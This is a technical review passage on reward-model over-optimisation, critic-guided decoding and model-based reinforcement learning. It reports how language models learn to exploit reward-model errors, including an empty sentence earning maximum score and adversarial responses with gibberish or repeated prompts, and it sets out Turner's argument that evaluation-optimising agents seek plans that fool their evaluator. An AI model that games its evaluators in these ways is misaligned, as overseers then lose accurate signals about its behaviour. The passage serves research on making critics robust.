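These limits all measure distance from the base model, but a reward model is reliable near its own training data, which may differ from the text the base model produces. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* applies a constraint like BCQ's to language-model training. The reward model learns both to score the responses in its training data and to predict each next token in them. A token is *supported* if the reward model gives it a non-zero probability. While the language model is being trained, the method sets the critic's value for every unsupported token to the lowest possible value and leaves the values of supported tokens unchanged.

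To check that this identifies unfamiliar text, the researchers compared the small reward models' preferences with a larger model's on responses from training runs. The small models agreed with the larger one on 75.9% of pairs whose responses contained only supported tokens, and on 58.1% of the other pairs. Guessing would give 50%. Unsupported tokens became more common as training went on, so some of the difference may be because the language model had had more time to learn to exploit the reward model's errors.

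In the main experiment, a 7-billion-parameter language model trained against reward models with 0.8 to 2.7 billion parameters, and an 8-billion-parameter model supplied the true reward. With the constraint, the true reward kept rising for all three sizes of reward model. With most of the alternatives, which included a KL penalty and ensembles of four reward models, it eventually fell. The constrained model could also move further from its starting point than models with a KL penalty before its true reward fell. This supports the idea that the direction of a change matters as well as its size.

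A guided decoder could use the same idea by discarding tokens that are very improbable in the critic's training data, although the experiments didn't test this. It would need a cut-off, because a neural language model almost never gives a token zero probability. Checking token by token would also miss unfamiliar text made of ordinary words. The constraint also wouldn't correct any wrong preference the reward model had learned from its own data, such as favouring confident answers.

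### Turner's objection to optimising evaluations

In a series of essays in 2022, including *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans*, the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner objects to the underlying design, in which an agent searches for plans that an evaluator will rate highly. He argues that such an agent aims for a high rating rather than for what the rating is supposed to measure. Some possible plans will get very high ratings because the evaluator misjudges them, and a more capable agent is more likely to find them. The design therefore works only if the evaluator is right about every plan the agent can consider.

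Turner compares a child who cares about working hard with one who cares about doing what his mother would judge to be hard work. Deceiving the mother helps only the second child get what he wants. Turner would rather train agents to care about the outcome itself.

One reply is that any agent that plans has to compare plans, so even an agent with good values would exploit errors in its own judgement. Turner answers that such an agent has no reason to look for plans that merely seem good to it, because they wouldn't achieve what it wants. For example, someone who wants to be healthy doesn't look for the most persuasive fake doctor. This answer doesn't apply to a decoder with a fixed critic, because the decoder keeps the highest-scoring text whatever the reason for the score.

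Another reply is that the evaluator can improve along with the planner, for instance if it has access to the planner's reasoning or help from other models. This works only while bad plans are easier to recognise than to disguise.

The planner doesn't have to search all possible plans. With best-of-16, it samples 16 responses from the base model and returns the one the critic scores highest. If one in a million of the base model's responses fools the critic, best-of-16 returns such a response at most 16 times in a million. The critic then only has to be right about the kinds of text that the base model writes fairly often.

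This protection limits good results as much as bad ones. If the base model writes a correct proof once in a million attempts, best-of-16 returns one at most 16 times in a million. Selecting at every block avoids this limit for both good and bad results. Suppose that a response gets a mistakenly high score from the critic only if it contains five unusual blocks in a row, each with a 5% chance under the base model. The base model writes all five about once in 3.2 million responses, so best-of-16 returns them at most five times in a million. If a decoder picks the best of 16 at every block and the critic scores each of the five above the alternatives, the decoder writes them all 5.5% of the time. The same calculation applies to a proof that needs five unusual steps.

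Bounded selection therefore answers Turner's objection only when the search is weak. Hard problems need a stronger search, which again requires a critic that scores rare text accurately.

The reply also depends on the base model seldom writing text that fools the critic. That may not hold if a developer has already trained the base model against the same critic or a similar one. For example, Tiwari and colleagues trained a language model that learned to write an empty sentence that earned the maximum score. A decoder using that model as its base would return the exploit even with n = 1, where the divergence from the base model is zero.

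## Retraining the critic on what the planner finds

Weakening the search leaves the critic's errors in place, but a planner that acts in a real environment can help remove them. If a robot's critic overrates a leap, the planner tries it, the robot falls, and the critic trains on the result. The search then helps training because it finds the actions whose estimated values most need correcting. Online model-based learning relies on this remedy more than on any other.

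Richard Sutton's Dyna (1991) was an early form of this approach. According to Lin and colleagues, Dyna introduced the idea of adding a learned model's simulated experience to real experience when training a policy. Each new real step can also be used to correct the model. DAgger (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) applies the same principle to imitation. A learner that has seen only an expert's path makes a small mistake, reaches a state the expert never visited, and has no example to follow. In DAgger, the learner acts, the expert provides the correct actions for the states it reaches, and the learner is retrained on these examples together with the earlier data.

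The same problem arises when a text critic learns only from unguided text. Suppose one in 1,000 of the base model's responses uses a dubious shortcut that works 20% of the time. A training set of 10,000 responses then contains about ten examples, so even the best estimate of the shortcut's success rate has a standard error of 13 percentage points. If guidance makes the shortcut appear in one response in five, another 10,000 guided responses add 2,000 examples, and the standard error falls below one point.

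### When the planner's data miss the error

This correction fails if the critic overrates actions that the planner never takes. In TD-MPC2 the planner collects the data, but the critic learns the value of the policy network π, from the target

r + γ Q(s′, π(s′))

The data record what happened after the planner's actions, but computing the target requires a value for the policy network's action. Lin and colleagues call this policy mismatch.

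Suppose the critic correctly values a careful step at 5, but values a leap at 9 when it is really worth 3. The planner looks three steps ahead, predicts the fall, and always takes the careful step. The policy network is trained only to maximise the critic's value, so it picks the leap. The training target for the previous state then includes the value of 9, and because the agent never actually leaps, it gets no experience that would correct this value. An agent without a planner would have leapt, fallen and corrected its critic.

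Using the planner's own actions in the targets would remove the mismatch, but Chang and colleagues point out that this takes a separate search for every training example, or 256 searches per update at the usual settings. Lin and colleagues instead pull the policy network towards the planner's data. In their algorithm, TD-M(PC)², the network maximises

Q(s, a) − α log π(a | s) + β log μ(a | s)

where μ is the probability that the planner gave to the action when it collected the data. The α term keeps the policy varied. If μ is 0.9 for the careful step and 0.001 for the leap, then with β = 1 and no α term the step scores 4.9 and the leap 2.1. The policy network now picks the step, so the target uses a value that the data support.

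The change takes fewer than ten lines of code. It greatly reduced overestimation on all four tasks where Lin and colleagues had measured it, including the humanoid task where TD-MPC2's critic's estimates were more than 2,000% too high. Across 14 tasks for a humanoid with hands, the average return more than doubled. On seven Control Suite tasks, the average gain was slight and came mostly from the simulated dog. Changing the strength of the pull made little difference on the two tasks where they tried it, and a policy network that only imitated the planner did nearly as well.

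Their theory supports the explanation less strongly than these results do. One theorem bounds how far the policy network can fall behind the planner after each round of training. With three-step plans and γ = 0.99, the bound multiplies the previous round's gap by 66, so it soon exceeds the largest possible return. The theorem is therefore consistent with errors building up but doesn't show that they do.

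Chang and colleagues argue that the planner is a poor model to imitate because its choices change too fast. They compared actions chosen 1,000 training steps apart and found that the planner's changed much more than the policy network's. MRS.Q, their algorithm with ten critics, makes no change to the policy network. It beat TD-M(PC)² on all four sets of tasks, but it started from a different algorithm, which was already far ahead on Gym. Their results also include both remedies applied to TD-MPC2, which allows a closer comparison. The table shows the change in average score after a million steps.

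| Change to TD-MPC2 | Gym | Control Suite | HumanoidBench, no hands | HumanoidBench, hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy pulled towards the planner's data | +0.21 | −0.02 | −0.07 | +0.22 |
| Minimum of ten critics | +0.07 | +0.03 | +0.02 | +0.11 |

Pulling the policy towards the planner helped on the two task sets where TD-MPC2 was weakest and slightly hurt performance on the others. BMPC, which also imitates its planner, had the highest Control Suite average of the methods compared. The planner's changing choices may add noise to the training, but imitation can evidently still be useful.

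### Repairing a model without new experience

Sometimes an agent can't collect more data, because the experience would be dangerous or expensive. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, propose asking people to correct the dynamics model instead. A person sees two imagined transitions and says which is more physically realistic. Training then raises the likelihood that the model gives to the preferred one, using

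P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁))

where ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the model's log-likelihoods for the two transitions. This is the usual formula for training a reward model on comparisons, with likelihood in place of reward.

The wording of the question affects how people judge imagined paths. In one example, an imagined path through a maze reaches the goal in three steps by passing through a wall, while a path that goes around the walls takes seven. Someone asked to judge success may prefer the shorter path and so reinforce the error, while someone asked to judge realism will reject it.

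Comparisons carry little information. Training a model from scratch took about a million of them to match or beat training on 1,000 recorded transitions. RENEW therefore starts from a trained model and collects comparisons on transitions where the members of an ensemble disagree. With 1,600 comparisons, the share of transitions the model predicted correctly rose from 83.8% to 96.5% in the smallest mazes and from 87.9% to 94.9% in the largest. Comparisons on randomly chosen transitions raised it to 89.7% and 93.2%. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, comparisons on random transitions made the trained model worse, while RENEW improved it.

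In these experiments, a program labeled each prediction by comparing it with the true next state, so the labels had none of the errors that human judges would make. Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured the model's accuracy and uncertainty, but not the return of a planner that used the repaired model. RENEW also has no signal to query a wrong transition when the ensemble's members agree on it.

A text generator usually has no dynamics model to repair, but the wording of the question put to readers still matters. Readers asked to choose the better of two solutions may favour the one with the expected answer, while readers asked whether each line follows from the last are more likely to catch a mistake that happens to cancel out. These line-by-line labels would train a process reward model rather than a critic.

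### What can contradict a text critic

A robot's critic gets its corrections from the physical world. For a text critic, the equivalent is whatever labels the finished text.

In mathematics and programming, a checker can label the text that the decoder writes under the critic's guidance, and a path the critic overrated gets a low label. The labels are only as accurate as the checker, though. Suppose a set of tests passes every correct program and 5% of the faulty ones. If 20% of the programs are correct, about one passing program in six is faulty. If only 1% are correct, 83% of the passing programs are faulty, and retraining teaches the critic to favour the faulty programs that pass. Reference answers can also be wrong. Databricks researchers building the training questions for *KARL* used a second language model to remove those that seemed ambiguous or had a wrong reference answer.

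For open-ended replies, the label usually comes from a reward model, which can make the same mistakes as the critic. Suppose careful readers would score a confident but wrong answer 0.3, the reward model scores it 0.9, and the critic predicts 0.7, which is 0.4 too high. Guided text contains many such answers, so after retraining the critic predicts 0.9. Its prediction now matches the label but is 0.6 too high. Retraining has removed the estimation error but left the critic with the wrong target.

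In *Evolutionary Guided Decoding*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) retrain a critic in this way. They sample four responses to each prompt and train the critic to predict the reward model's score for the finished response from each prefix. They then repeat the process with responses from the guided model. In multi-turn dialogue, GPT-4 preferred the final system's replies to the unguided model's 77.5% of the time. GPT-4 had not labelled the training data, so this is some evidence that the replies really improved, although it doesn't show how much the second round added. Liu and colleagues treat this comparison as a supplementary check and base their main conclusions on KL divergence and reward scores, which can't reveal errors in the reward model that produces them.

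Fresh labels from outside the loop help. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated repeated rounds of RLHF, with a trusted "gold" reward model standing in for people. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round as the trained reward models came closer to the gold one. The gains levelled off after three rounds, and some over-optimisation always remained. Restarting the language model from its original weights in each round was the most robust approach, although it left less room for optimisation.

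### Two ways to train a critic for guided text

Zhou and colleagues designed Q♯'s training to avoid a mismatch between the text the critic learns from and the text it has to score. For each training example, they choose a random switching point. The guided model writes up to that point, the base model finishes the response, and a checker marks it. Every prefix after the switch gets that mark as its label. They add the new examples to the old ones, refit the critic and repeat.

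In Q♯, the guided model writes the opening of each training text and the base model finishes it, so the critic trains on prefixes that guidance reaches. Q♯'s regularised value depends only on how often the base model would succeed from each prefix, so the target stays fixed when the guidance changes. In Liu and colleagues' method, the guided model also finishes the text, so each new critic learns the value of the previous round's guidance. That is closer to how the decoder will continue, but the target changes every round.

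Zhou and colleagues' convergence proof covers a version that also generates one random token at the switch. The random token gives the critic data on tokens that the current guidance avoids, the kind of data TD-MPC2's critic lacked in the leap example.

The second round raised validation accuracy from 82.3% to 83.5% on GSM8K and from 67.4% to 68.5% on MATH. Further rounds didn't improve it much. The second round also added data, so some of the gain may come from having more data rather than from the guided openings. Most of the benefit on GSM8K was available without retraining. On the GSM8K test problems, the base model solved 69.1%, controlled decoding with a critic trained only on base-model text solved 77.8%, and Q♯ solved 78.4%. The KL divergence was 2.7 for Q♯ and 6.4 for controlled decoding.

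Guidance added even less when the critic also chose the best of eight finished answers. On GSM8K, accuracy was 86.0% with guided answers and 85.9% with unguided ones, and on MATH it was 54.0% with both. The critic apparently used much the same information to guide the answers as to choose among them.

*KARL* trains its critic on attempts by the same model that the critic will guide. In BrowseComp-Plus, its main test of guided search, the model must find a person or thing that fits several clues scattered across about 100,000 documents. The researchers first trained the model on similar questions with reinforcement learning, then recorded its attempts and marked each one right or wrong. The critic learned to predict that mark after every token the model wrote, but not after tokens in the documents that the search tool returned.

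The researchers ran 17 guided searches per question, with two candidates at each step, and chose the answer by a vote weighted by the critic's scores. Accuracy rose from 59.6% for a single unguided attempt to 70.4%. The weighted vote was more accurate than a plain vote, and both were more accurate than returning the highest-scoring attempt.

This comparison combines the effects of guidance, voting and much more computation. A closely related version of the agent, trained on two tasks, reached 69.5% by making 20 unguided attempts and then composing a final answer from them. The test had 230 questions, so each figure has a standard error of about three points, and the difference between the two methods could easily be due to chance.

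The critic in *KARL* has the right target because it was trained on attempts by the model it guides, not on a different model's completions. But those attempts were all generated without the critic's guidance. Choosing between two candidates per step is weak selection, though its effects can add up over an attempt with dozens of steps. A further round of training on guided attempts would show whether the critic still predicts success on them.

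A critic that is more accurate on unfamiliar text might need retraining less often. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) compared an ordinary critic with a generative one, which produces its judgement as text. The generative critic was modestly more accurate on problems like the training data, and its advantage grew as the problems became less familiar. On AIME 2024, its squared error was less than half the ordinary critic's. But unfamiliar problems test a critic less severely than text that a search has selected for its high score.

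### Looking for the errors on purpose

Ordinary guidance finds a critic's errors by accident, whereas adversarial training looks for them. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, train a language model to write responses that one reward model likes and a second one doesn't. Its reward is

R₁ − λR₂

as long as the target model's score R₁ is above the average for ordinary responses, and a low value otherwise. They keep the responses on which the two reward models disagree unusually strongly. Each becomes the losing half of a new training pair, with a good ordinary response as the winner. After adding about 1,000 pairs, they retrain the reward model from scratch and attack it again.

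The attack worked on some of the strongest open reward models of the time. One gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and a third to text without punctuation. Human judges agreed that the attacking response was worse in 79% to 100% of cases, depending on the reward model. Language-model judges were less reliable. For one reward model, people confirmed 83% of the attacks, while DeepSeek-R1 confirmed 71% and Llama 405B only 24%. A developer who relied on Llama 405B would have thought that reward model fairly robust.

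After two rounds, the attack stopped working. Language models could then train against the repaired reward model for two to three times as many steps before getting worse. In the simulated experiments, their best result during training improved only slightly. Adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the final results worse, probably because the attacks were too alike. The process took three times as much computation as ordinary training.

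The second reward model replaces a human judge, so the method misses any response that both models overrate. Even after an attack stops working, a different search might still find weaknesses. For a guided decoder, the most relevant attack would be its own search run with many more candidates than usual. Bukharin and colleagues, however, tested only finished responses.

### One round of retraining

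The methods above suggest the following procedure for a critic that guides a decoder.

1. **Collect guided text.** Freeze the critic and generate with the base model, block length and number of candidates that the finished system will use. Save a random sample of the rejected candidates too. If the critic underrates a good path, the decoder never follows it, and the mistake never gets a label.

2. **Label it.** Complete each saved prefix with the policy whose success the critic should predict, and have a checker mark the results. Where no checker exists, people should judge at least a sample of the highest-scoring texts, because errors there do the most damage.

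3. **Refit on old and new data together.** A critic that sees only the latest guided text may forget why it gave low scores to earlier mistakes, and the search can then return to them.

4. **Search again and retest.** The new critic will lead the decoder to different text, so its accuracy on the text from step 1 is not enough. Run the search on new prompts and have a scorer that took no part in the labelling judge the results. For open-ended text, this could be a panel of people or a reward model with different pretraining and different preference data. Compare the results with those of the old critic and of unguided sampling at the same cost.

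5. **Decide whether to continue.** Another round is worthwhile if the held-out score has risen and the critic still overrates the text it selects. If the critic's own score has risen while the held-out score has fallen, go back to the previous critic and examine the labels before collecting more data.

Two rounds were enough for Q♯ and for the adversarial method, but small gains are hard to measure. At an accuracy of 83%, a test on 1,000 problems has a standard error of 1.2 points, as large as Q♯'s gain from its second round on GSM8K. Testing both critics on the same problems reduces the noise. Picking the best of several rounds brings back the optimizer's curse. If five critics are equally good, the highest test score will be on average about 1.4 points above that critic's true accuracy, so the final figure should come from problems that weren't used to choose the critic.
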